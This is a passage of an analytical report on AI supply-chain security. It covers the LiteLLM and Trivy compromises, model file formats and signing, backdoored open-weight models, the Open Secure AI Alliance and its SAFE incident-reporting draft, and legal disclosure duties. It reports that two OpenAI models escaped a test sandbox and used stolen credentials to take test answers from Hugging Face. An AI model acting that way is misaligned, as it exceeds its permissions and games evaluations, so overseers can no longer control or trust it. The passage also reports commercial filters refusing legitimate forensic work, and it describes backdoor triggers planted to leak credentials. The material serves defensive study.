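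One of the systems that ran the scanner belonged to LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to many AI services. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) say they believe the attack spread because LiteLLM's build system accepted whichever version of Trivy was current and ran the scan in the same environment that held the keys for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March someone used those keys to publish two poisoned versions. A Python security advisory reproduced by Openwall (2026) gives the same cause. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives times almost three hours apart.

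LiteLLM responded by separating the stages of its build system and starting to sign its releases. It suffered another breach on 21 October 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in May the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. It removed the file but never cancelled the key. The attacker used the key to enter the tool and take an access token for the company's code. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the attacker used one engineer's account to start the release, another to approve it and a third to delete records. Requiring two people to approve an action gives little protection if one intruder can obtain both people's credentials.

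Martin, citing the security company Wiz, reports that the October version had about 49,000 downloads. Within hours the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. Such access would let the attacker run models at the victims' expense but not obtain the weights.

Few AI companies have confirmed harm from attacks of this kind. OpenAI's two incidents in 2026 involved other packages (Axios and the TanStack group).

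| Company | Compromised component | What the company confirmed or did | Loss not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers | LiteLLM, March | It had suffered a breach | Customers' datasets and details of their projects |
| Meta | LiteLLM, through Mercor | It paused its work with Mercor | Its training methods |
| OpenAI | Axios, March | A malicious version ran in the process that signs its Mac applications | The signing certificate, which OpenAI thinks the attacker probably did not get |
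| OpenAI | TanStack, May | Attackers reached two employees' devices and took some credentials from internal code repositories | User data and intellectual property; OpenAI found no evidence of either |

Fortune (2026) reported Mercor's confirmation but described the claims about its customers' data as unconfirmed. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating. If the claims are true, the attackers obtained algorithmic insights from a supplier without entering any developer's network. No company reported losing model weights in these articles or in OpenAI's own accounts, *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) and *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026).

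The number of victims beyond AI companies is also uncertain. Help Net Security reports that the security firm Hudson Rock linked an archive from the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business and Samsung. A company's domain might be in the archive because of one employee's password, so 2,488 is not a count of companies whose own systems the attackers entered.

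### A scanner that holds the keys to every model

Trivy became dangerous because it ran where it could reach other people's keys, and some AI testing tools have to be given keys to work. AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, checks AI services for more than 1,600 known flaws, inspects tools that agents use, and tests whether attacks can make a model break its rules. To test a commercial model this way, it needs the owner's access key.

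The AI-Infra-Guard scanner has no login. Its developers told Help Net Security that they designed it for a single operator and recommend putting a password-protected server and a firewall in front of it. Anyone who can reach an unprotected copy has access to a program that holds the keys to every model under test. A stolen key normally gives only a customer's access, but it could expose much more if a developer is testing an unreleased model or one without filters.

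AI-Infra-Guard also uses a language model to judge files that may contain an attacker's instructions to deceive the model. The developers separate the file's text from their own instructions, but say that this reduces the risk without removing it. The scanner's accuracy depends on the model its user chooses. On a public set of 5,520 samples, models wrongly flagged between 1.2 and 18.67 per cent of the harmless ones.

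This doesn't justify hiding the scanner's source code. The keys are in each user's installation, and anyone who reads the code can see that it lacks a login. Users should give the scanner a separate key with a spending limit and cancel the key after the test.

### File formats that cannot run code

Model files used to be a simple way to attack anyone who opened them. Developers commonly saved models with Pickle, Python's method for storing objects. A Pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one of those instructions can call any function available to Python. Python carries out the instructions when it loads the file, so a file that appears to hold weights can also copy passwords or install a program.

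Safetensors leaves out instructions altogether. The file has three parts:

1. The first eight bytes give the length of a header.
2. The header lists each block of weights, with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file.
3. The rest of the file contains the numbers.

The Safetensors loader reads the header, checks that the positions make sense and copies the numbers into memory. For example, a block with two rows and three columns of two-byte numbers should occupy 12 bytes. If an attacker changes the number of columns in the header to 1,000, the expected size becomes 4,000 bytes, and the loader rejects the file because the sizes don't match. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Safetensors in 2023 for Hugging Face and two partners and found no flaw that let a file run code.

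Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) recommends Safetensors for sharing weights alone and GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses, for weights with extra information. Neither format is designed to carry code, but the program that reads the file can still have bugs. Tokarev and Itach list GGUF headers among the places where llama.cpp can miscalculate how much memory it needs. A safe format also doesn't protect against weights that someone has trained to make the model misbehave.

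The Safetensors specification describes only how to arrange numbers, so a company can use it for a secret model and keep every file private.

### How to sign a model file

Signing lets a machine confirm that nobody has altered a model's files since the developer approved them. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the process works as follows:

1. A program calculates a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
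2. The developer signs the list with a private key that lasts only a few minutes. A certificate links the key to the developer's verified identity.
3. A public log records the signature, the certificate and a hash of what the developer signed. The developer can watch the log for signatures that it did not make.
4. Before loading the model, the receiving machine calculates the hashes again, compares them with the list and checks the signature against the log.

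Like the hashes used in attestation, the published values reveal almost nothing about the weights. The log does show who signed and when, and the full list would also show how many files the model has. A company that serves its model only from its own machines can use the same open-source software and keep both the list and the log private.

A signature shows who released a file, but not whether the release was safe. Google warns that signatures cannot rule out malicious intent by the developer. LiteLLM (2026) says that in the October attack its own release system built, signed and published the malicious version, so the signature would have reassured users who checked it. Signing keys are also a target for attackers. OpenAI replaced its certificates after both of its 2026 incidents, and Mac users had to update their applications.

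### Inventories and delayed updates

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every package in a product with its version and supplier, including packages that other packages depend on. After Log4Shell, a company with a complete inventory could search it for Log4j within minutes, while a company without one had to examine each of its systems. Software can produce the inventory automatically in open formats such as SPDX and CycloneDX.

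An inventory of LiteLLM's finished product would not have included Trivy, because the scanner was part of the build system. A developer of a proprietary model should therefore also list the tools that build, test and sign its software. The developer has a reason to keep the completed inventory private, since an attacker could search it for components with known flaws. The inventory's format and the program that generates it can be public.

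Companies can also specify exactly which code they accept by using a hash, which identifies one exact copy, instead of a version label, which the project's owner can move to different code. The attackers sent Trivy's users to malicious code by moving version labels. OpenAI traced the Axios incident to a movable label and to the lack of a minimum age for new packages. It said the two devices affected in the TanStack attack had not yet received settings that would have blocked the download.

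A minimum age works when somebody detects a bad release quickly.

| Malicious release | Approximate time until detection or removal | Would a seven-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tensorlake's software kit, October 2026 | 11 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 2 hours | Yes |
| Trivy, 19 March 2026 | 3 hours | Yes |
| xz, 2024 | 5 weeks | No |

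Tensorlake sells sandboxes for AI agents. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that the sandbox itself was not compromised, but programmers installed the kit on their own computers, outside the sandbox's protection.

Waiting to install new versions also delays urgent fixes. A company that had waited a week to fix Log4j would have been open to attack for that week. Companies therefore need a way to approve urgent fixes sooner, after someone has examined them. Waiting also works only if other people examine new releases first. Security companies now scan public repositories for this purpose, so a developer who waits does not have to rely on less careful users being attacked first.

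### The limits of testing a downloaded model

Developers of proprietary models sometimes use open-weight models as components, such as filters or graders of test answers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises joint guidance on the risks of open-weight models, which Microsoft and NVIDIA issued in October 2026. The guidance advises organisations to verify a model's origin before testing its behaviour. Testing cannot establish what a file is, and anyone who redistributes a model may have removed its safeguards. If a model has no signature, organisations should record its integrity as an unresolved risk.

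Two experiments support this caution. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in an Alibaba model. When the altered model encountered its trigger while working as a programming assistant, it disclosed the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. A tester who did not know the triggers would be unlikely to find them by chance.

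A signature would reveal changes made after release but not a backdoor inserted by the original developer. Microsoft and NVIDIA also accept that checks before deployment cannot remove every problem, and that retraining may lag behind new attacks. They recommend adding controls an organisation can update quickly, such as filters and access limits. A developer with secret weights is safest giving a downloaded model no credentials and running it on machines that cannot reach the weights.

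### Whether closed tools would be safer

The 2020 attack on SolarWinds shows that buying proprietary software does not avoid the problem. SolarWinds sold Orion, a closed-source program for managing networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence officers got into the company's build system. When Orion was being compiled, their program replaced one source file with an altered copy and then put the original back. SolarWinds signed the resulting software and sent it to customers from March 2020.

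About 18,000 customers installed the altered software, and the hackers broke into roughly 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security firm FireEye discovered the attack that December while investigating a theft of its own tools. The malicious code had gone unnoticed for about nine months, compared with five weeks for xz. Two cases are too few to establish that tampering is found sooner in open software, but Freund could trace a half-second delay into the source code, whereas Orion's customers had only the compiled program.

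In the SolarWinds, xz and first LiteLLM attacks, at least part of the malicious code was also missing from the project's main source code and was added when somebody built or published the release, so reading the source would not have been enough to find it all. A reproducible build could have exposed the difference between the source and the release, but outsiders can perform one only if they have the source. SolarWinds later began building its software in separate environments and comparing the results, which gives a closed supplier some of the same protection. Anderson's model mostly does not apply to such attacks, because it concerns accidental bugs that testers find at random.

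Aqua says the Trivy attack did not affect its commercial products because they have a separate build system with its own credentials, and because the company waits and carries out a security review before it adopts code from the open-source version. A company can take all of these precautions with open-source components, so Aqua's experience does not necessarily favour closed software. LiteLLM says the March attack did not affect users of its official packaged image, which fixed the version of every component, or people who installed LiteLLM from the source code.

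Closed suppliers have some advantages. A customer can require security reviews by contract and sue if the supplier breaches it, while volunteer maintainers have no such obligation to users. A supplier can also limit who receives its software, so fewer criminals will study it. But its product usually contains open-source components too, and customers depend on the supplier to patch those components.

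A developer of a proprietary model can keep much of the benefit of open-source components while limiting the risk to its weights. It can do this by keeping its own copies of the components, building them from source, and reviewing each update before it reaches the machines that hold the weights. Following RAND's advice to use as little outside code as possible near the weights makes this practical, because there are fewer components to review. The developer should also report the flaws it finds to the original projects. Otherwise its copies will gradually diverge from the public ones, and each new version will take longer to check.

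## Which companies share security tools and why

A developer that reports a flaw to an open-source project spends its own engineers' time, but every user of the project benefits, including the developer's rivals. Publishing a whole security tool has the same effect on a larger scale, since the maker pays to write it and other companies can copy it for almost nothing. Economists call such a tool a public good because one company's use leaves just as much for the rest, and the maker cannot easily exclude those who did not pay. Companies tend to produce too few public goods because each would rather wait for another to pay for them.

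Suppose a tool costs $3 million to write and would save each of ten companies $1 million in losses from break-ins. The ten would save $10 million in total, but none of them would write the tool alone. They could split the cost at $300,000 each, as long as few of them use the tool without paying.

Companies also have a selfish reason to want their suppliers, and even their rivals, to be well protected. When the LiteLLM attack of March 2026 reached Mercor, a supplier to Meta, perfect security inside Meta would not have protected anything it had entrusted to Mercor. Suppliers left to themselves tend to spend too little on security because their customers bear part of the loss from a breach. Giving them a free tool may therefore be a developer's cheapest way to protect itself.

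### When sharing pays

A company that has already written a tool for its own use has paid for developing it, whether or not it publishes the tool. It only has to compare the added benefits of publishing with the added costs. The table compares these for three companies with the same tool, using invented figures in thousands of dollars a year.

| Effect of publishing | Chip maker | Delivery company | Firm that sells the tool |
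|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that outsiders find and fix | +100 | +100 | +100 |
| Fewer breaches at suppliers | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| Extra sales of other products | +500 | 0 | +100 |
| Preparing and maintaining the public version | −200 | −200 | −200 |
| Sales lost because the tool is free | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |
| Total | +450 | −50 | −950 |

The chip maker gains the most because people who adopt the free tool need hardware to run it on. The delivery company almost breaks even, and would publish its tool if the outside fixes were worth $200,000 instead of $100,000. The totals leave out what other companies save by adopting the tool, so a company can reasonably keep a tool private even if it would be worth millions to others.

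Companies also share tools to establish common standards. A file format or an identity check is useful only if other companies' software accepts it, and rivals are more likely to adopt one that no competitor can later charge for. Hugging Face hosts other people's models, so it benefits directly when they save their weights in the safer Safetensors format. It has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, according to NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*.

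When developers of proprietary models share security tools, they risk losing sales. Some tools, such as a filter built from a commercial model, would also give rivals part of the model itself. Sharing a traffic cap or an approval system is much less risky. Few customers choose a model because of its developer's approval system, so a rival that copied the system would probably take no business away.

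### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July 2026, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop and share open technology for protecting software and AI agents. Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense* counted 27 founding members, while the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, named 37 on the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that membership had passed 120 within about a week.

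In late October NVIDIA's launch page listed 122 partners, including NVIDIA itself. The true number was probably higher, because the list omitted GitLab, which hosts software projects and had announced on 19 October that it was joining. Mark Weatherford, NVIDIA's head of cybersecurity policy, told Tech.eu that hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were absent at the launch and still absent in October. When Tech.eu asked about OpenAI, Weatherford mentioned the queue but did not say that OpenAI was in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* found no clear reason why Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had stayed out. Google is indirectly connected through one member, Wiz, a security company it agreed to buy in 2025.

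Opposition to open weights does not explain most of the absences, since OpenAI, Google and Meta have all released open-weight models. Tech.eu cites a report that OpenAI and Google signed the open letter in support of open-source AI that led to the alliance, and the Linux Foundation names Meta among the signatories. Such opposition may better explain Anthropic's absence, because the company has kept the weights of its Claude models secret.

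These companies do work together on other security projects. OpenAI and Anthropic helped found the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). In March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were among seven donors that gave a total of $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). In June the same three developers joined Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) describes as a coordinated effort, with a shared response team, to fix and disclose flaws in critical open-source software. All three run large amounts of that software, so they benefit from the repairs, and they can help pay for them without revealing anything about their models.

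Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it troubling that one company, NVIDIA, largely directed an industry consortium. NVIDIA transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after its launch. Vaughan-Nichols expects companies to contribute more readily now that they no longer appear to be joining an NVIDIA project.

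A neutral host can decide who joins and who owns the trademarks, but it has less influence over who writes the code. NVIDIA still leads some of the work. On 1 December it released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other alliance members to measure and reduce risks in AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that the tools are available on GitHub and that an independent benchmarking company has adopted their list of risks to compare open-weight and proprietary models. The developer of a proprietary model could use the same tests without showing anyone its weights, but only that developer could retrain the model to correct any problems the tests found.

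### What the members contribute

A selection from NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* shows that the members' contributions are very different in kind.

| Member | Contribution | What the public can get | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do | Open-source code | Online shopping and cloud computing |
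| Uber | ADR, a system that reconstructs what an agent did and why | Open-source code for key components | Rides and deliveries |
| Capital One | VulnHunter, which looks for flaws in code | Open-source code | Banking |
| Mistral | Shieldstral, a filter for text and other media | Open weights | AI models |
| Okta | Examples of how agents can log in to business software securely | An open protocol, with examples in development | Identity software |
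| CrowdStrike | Work on adapting NVIDIA's Nemotron models to detect attacks | Published research | Security software |

Uber is most like the delivery company in the example above. It sells no security software, so it loses no customers by publishing parts of ADR, which handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day inside the company. Other businesses that adopt the code may find faults that affect Uber too.

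Okta and CrowdStrike are in a different position because they sell security. Okta's examples help agents connect to business software through an open protocol, which could make companies more willing to use agents and to buy Okta's service for managing the agents' identities. CrowdStrike has published research but is building the adapted model for its own product. These are reasonable business decisions, but because of them the number of members is a poor measure of how much code the alliance has made available. Several of the tools, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak, also predate the alliance.

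NVIDIA has the largest commercial interest. Anyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips, and anyone who adds the Sentry monitor to OpenShell needs NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA is also buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but had not completed the purchase by December. The most prominent evidence for the alliance's position comes from Hugging Face, which also helped draft the alliance's first proposal. These ties do not make the evidence false, but they are a good reason to go by Hugging Face's own account instead of the summaries of it.

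The alliance also has a political purpose. In July the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Weatherford told Tech.eu that NVIDIA wanted to get ahead of the debate on regulation. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many such initiatives try to set industry standards before governments intervene.

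### Open tools and open weights

The Open Secure AI Alliance argues for open tools and open weights together. In a heading of *AI security has to be built in the open*, it calls models, weights and agent harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) all "foundational to secure AI". But the two proposals have different risks, and a company can accept one and reject the other.

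The argument for open tools is that an agent's safety depends on much more than its model. An agent also has an identity, permissions, a harness, filters and a log, and each of them can fail. If the code for these parts is public, many organisations can inspect it, test it and reuse the corrections. NVIDIA says that safety depends on all these parts and "not just on whether model weights are open or closed". The argument applies equally to proprietary models. GitLab, for example, publishes the source code of the gateway through which its customers reach AI features, and lets them choose either proprietary or open-weight models (*Building AI security in the open*, 2026).

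The Linux Foundation argues in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that organisations with the weights can run a model on their own machines, adapt it and keep it if a supplier changes its terms. It also argues that open weights could increase competition by letting more companies build on strong models, and that defenders need equally capable models because attackers already use advanced AI. The foundation accepts that nobody can control weights after their release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but thinks a stronger open ecosystem is a better response than a ban.

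Gene Moody of the software company Action1 objected that once a model runs on somebody's own computer, its safety controls are just another layer of software that the user can remove. His objection is strong against open weights, since a criminal can strip the refusals from a downloaded model, but weak against open tools. A criminal who deletes OpenShell from his own machine doesn't affect the copy that a bank uses to restrict its agents.

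NVIDIA argues that closed weights do not stop determined attackers from finding or exploiting powerful AI. That is true of the most capable attackers, though secrecy can still keep a model from the much larger number of people who could misuse it but could not steal it. A developer can publish its sandbox, log format and most of its testing software while keeping its weights secret, so it can share these tools without first deciding whether open weights would help defenders enough to outweigh the benefit of secrecy.

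Other critics focused on who had joined and who would be responsible. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major frontier developers needed to take part and that the industry needed to agree on liability rules for when an agent exceeds its limits. In IT Brew's *What the latest alliance for open source AI means for cybersecurity*, Frank Dickson of the research company IDC pointed out that people have already slipped malicious code into open-source projects, and asked how anyone can validate volunteers' work. He expects more projects to sign their code, although the attacker in LiteLLM's second breach produced a properly signed malicious version.

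### Hugging Face's forensic investigation

The alliance's main example is an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face described the intrusion on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability and had used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face reports in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its own monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, first detected the attack. To work out what the attacker had done, its staff then ran AI agents over the complete log of the attacker's actions, which had more than 17,000 entries. At two minutes per entry, a person would have needed about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks.

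The team first sent this material to leading commercial models. In an explanation quoted by The Stack, it said the providers' filters blocked the requests because the analysis required large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face did not name the models in July, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* says a later Hugging Face report identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

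Supporters of open models have made stronger claims about the episode. NVIDIA says that Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to "contain the intrusion", and the Linux Foundation says that the defenders could analyse and repair the damage only because they had open models. Hugging Face describes a narrower role for the model, in reconstructing events. According to noze, GLM 5.2 helped rebuild the timeline, decode the malicious code and list the credentials involved. A list of stolen credentials does help end an intrusion, because the victim needs to know which ones to cancel. But noze also reports that Hugging Face failed to connect its alerts during the attack, and using a different model for the later analysis would not have corrected that.

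The episode is good evidence that defenders can lose access to a commercial model when they need it most. A filter can't distinguish investigators from attackers by the text alone when both submit the same malicious code. Hugging Face advised other organisations to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it in advance. The episode is not evidence that GLM 5.2 was better at the work, because the closed models refused to do it.

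The Hugging Face incident is also weak evidence about whether security tools should be open. An open-source sandbox, scanner or log format would not have stopped the commercial filters from blocking the requests. Hugging Face needed a model that would answer, and it could have directed it with either open or closed software. A provider could also have solved much of the problem without releasing any weights, by verifying Hugging Face's identity in advance and relaxing the filter for its account. The investigators would still have had to send the attacker's data to another company, unless the provider let them run the protected model on their own hardware.

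### Restricted access for defenders

Developers of proprietary models have begun to offer special access for security work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Participants send their questions to the developer's servers, and the weights stay there.

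| | Restricted access to a closed model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model | Organisations that the developer approves | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| What happens if someone misuses it | The developer can close the account | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Where a defender's data goes | To the developer, in the usual arrangement | It can stay on the defender's machines |
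| What happens if the developer changes its policy | The defender may lose access | The defender keeps a working copy |

Restricted access protects the developer's secrets well, but it does not help unapproved organisations during an attack. A small hospital or a company in a country the developer does not serve is unlikely to get approval. Even an approved organisation must trust the developer not to withdraw access or change the filters.

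These programmes compete with shared tools less directly than one might expect from the arguments about openness. IT Brew notes that NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and CrowdStrike belong to both Glasswing and the alliance, and Dickson describes the alliance as the next extension of what Glasswing tried to do. An engineer given access to a proprietary model can use it to find a flaw in an open-source library and publish the corrected code, while the model's developer gives away only the use of the model.

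### The SAFE proposal

The alliance's first joint proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), would share information about failures. The Linux Foundation published a draft on 4 August 2026, written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members. In early September the alliance still presented SAFE on its website as a request for comments, so it was not yet a working service.

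Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered someone else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no authority to do so. They would also report certain near misses. Suppose that an agent in a developer's security test finds an open internet connection and uses a stolen password to enter another company's server. Under the draft, the developer would act as follows:

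1. It preserves the evidence, including the agent's instructions, its actions, and the permissions and credentials it used.
2. It tells the other company as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds a limit of 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data.
3. It sends SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
4. It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where security and the law allow, and an update on its repairs within 90 days.

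SAFE's analysts would compare this incident report with others. If several developers had left test machines connected to the internet, SAFE could publish a way to prevent it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists forms this could take, including reusable tests, detection rules and sample configurations. The resulting tools would be public, but the incident records would stay confidential.

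The records would need careful protection because they could expose a proprietary model. An agent's complete log may contain its system prompt, the names of internal machines and the raw reasoning that developers hide from rivals. Some of SAFE's members compete with each other, and antitrust law limits what competitors may exchange. The draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control the findings. It would admit government agencies only as observers.

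The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a precedent. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have used it since 1976 to report mistakes and near misses in confidence. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. SAFE has no comparable protection for companies that report, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). A regulator or a victim's lawyers might therefore use a developer's frank report against it.

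NVIDIA's Justin Boitano told Axios that an agent's harness could serve as its flight recorder because it can observe everything the agent does. In aviation, accident investigators read the flight recorders, while NASA's reporting system relies mainly on people's written accounts. SAFE would combine the two by asking companies to volunteer reports and keep detailed machine records. That would make the reports more useful but riskier for a company to file. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, said there had been very little pushback, though he was speaking before anyone had to file a report under the scheme.

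Many industries already have information-sharing centres. American banks and other financial companies set theirs up in 1999, and electricity companies and hospitals have similar bodies. Members send in details of attacks, often anonymously, and receive warnings in return. Much of this material goes only to members, which gives companies a reason to join and keep contributing. SAFE would publish its recommendations openly, so more organisations would benefit, but a company could use them without reporting its own failures. Under the draft, SAFE members would also often have to report what their own agents did to others, whereas banks usually report what criminals did to them.

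How much SAFE can learn will depend on who participates. OpenAI and Anthropic models caused the best-known incidents of this kind in July, and neither company belongs to the alliance. Cybersecurity Dive called it unclear how much support the guidelines would get without them. Reporting channels for AI are already fragmented. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* criticizes existing channels because they are hard to find, collect incompatible information and leave whoever finds a flaw to notify every affected developer. The initiative built its own reporting service to address these problems. If SAFE uses a different format, operators and researchers will have one more system to learn.

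### The case for an open resource hub

Gekker and colleagues' survey of AI security priorities gives some evidence about which shared projects are worth paying for. Fourteen workshop participants scored the importance of each proposal, and seven other experts rated how difficult each would be to carry out. An easy project of moderate importance could rank above a vital but difficult one on the combined cost-effectiveness score.

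The open repository of trusted tools and guidance ranked first for cost-effectiveness but did not reach the top ten for importance. The experts evidently saw it as a cheap improvement and considered other work more important. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and was one of only two proposals on both lists. Gekker and colleagues' findings therefore support something like SAFE more than the repository's first place would suggest, although the experts rated the general idea and not this draft.

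So few people did the scoring that small differences in rank mean little. The authors also have commercial interests beyond Irregular's security testing business. One author co-founded Watertight AI, which develops tools to monitor AI agents, and the paper's proposals on agents could enlarge its market. RAND told its independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to check whether the interests had influenced the recommendations. Watertight AI's disclosure does not list the repository either, so the repository's first place is less suspect than some of the other results.

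A free repository would face the same problem as the tool that ten companies wanted and none would write alone. Its users would save time and avoid bad software, but each could leave others to run it. Someone would have to keep examining new versions and removing abandoned tools for as long as the repository existed. A recommendation would bring a tool more users, which would make it a more attractive target for attacks like the one that used Trivy against its users in March 2026. The curators would have to warn users quickly when a trusted tool became unsafe.

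## Legal duties to disclose and rights to withhold

A company that donates a tool to a shared repository may lose the legal right to stop rivals from using the ideas in it. Some laws require AI developers to describe parts of their security but let them leave out details that would help thieves or competitors.

### Trade secrets in published tools

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws protect information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, sets nearly the same test. Owners can sue people who steal a secret or break a promise to keep it. They can't sue a rival who discovers the same thing independently, and they usually can't sue someone who works it out by taking apart a lawfully bought product.

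Model weights pass this test as long as the developer guards them, and its access controls and confidentiality contracts help show that it took reasonable steps. Publishing a security tool ends protection only for what readers can learn from it. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose their right in a secret if they disclose it to people who have no duty to protect it.

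Deleting a leaked file may not make its contents secret again. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeal court overturned an order against a man who had posted a program for decrypting DVDs. So many people had copied the program by then that the information in it was probably no longer secret, even if it had first been obtained improperly. A developer that publishes code by mistake, as Anthropic did with Claude Code, therefore has little time to contain the leak.

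Trade-secret law works best against rivals and former employees, who have money to lose and are within reach of a court. It does little to deter a foreign intelligence agency, and a court order cannot recover every copy of stolen weights.

### A tool that contains part of the serving code

Suppose a company writes a program to monitor traffic leaving the machines that run its secret model. To predict how much traffic is normal, the program includes the company's scheduler, the part of its serving code that decides which requests each chip handles together. The scheduler lets every chip do 20 per cent more work, which cuts the annual cost of serving customers from $120 million to $100 million. The company publishes the whole program under Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence.

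The scheduling method stops being a trade secret on release. A rival with the same costs can then adopt it and also save $20 million a year, so the company keeps its saving but loses its advantage. The company still owns the copyright in the code, but copyright doesn't cover the method, and the licence lets anyone reuse the code. The licence also lets users use any of the company's patents that the published code would otherwise infringe. If the company has not yet applied for a patent, it has a year from release to do so in the United States, but in Europe it has normally lost the chance.

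The weights remain a trade secret because the program doesn't contain them. The alarm threshold, which is in a private settings file, and the rest of the serving code are also still trade secrets, except for anything readers can infer from the scheduler. The company could have avoided the loss by keeping the scheduler private and having the public program accept its traffic forecast as input. Reviewers could still have checked how the monitor responds to unusual traffic.

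### What developers must tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. They must test their models, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them from cyberattack. An open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out.

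Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer states which attackers its defences are meant to stop, including insiders and outside criminals, and adopts measures to match. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since stealing it would add little risk.

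Under the Code, developers disclose more to officials than to the public. They give their full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Developers publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove anything that would undermine their defences or expose sensitive commercial information.

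Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps to apply the act to keep the trade secrets and source code they receive confidential. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", and they must store it securely and delete it when they no longer need it. The article makes an exception for disclosures that trade-secret law permits, such as a whistleblower's report of wrongdoing.

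### The Commission's requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, including how developers protect models against physical, human and AI-related threats. The Commission sent another set, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries.

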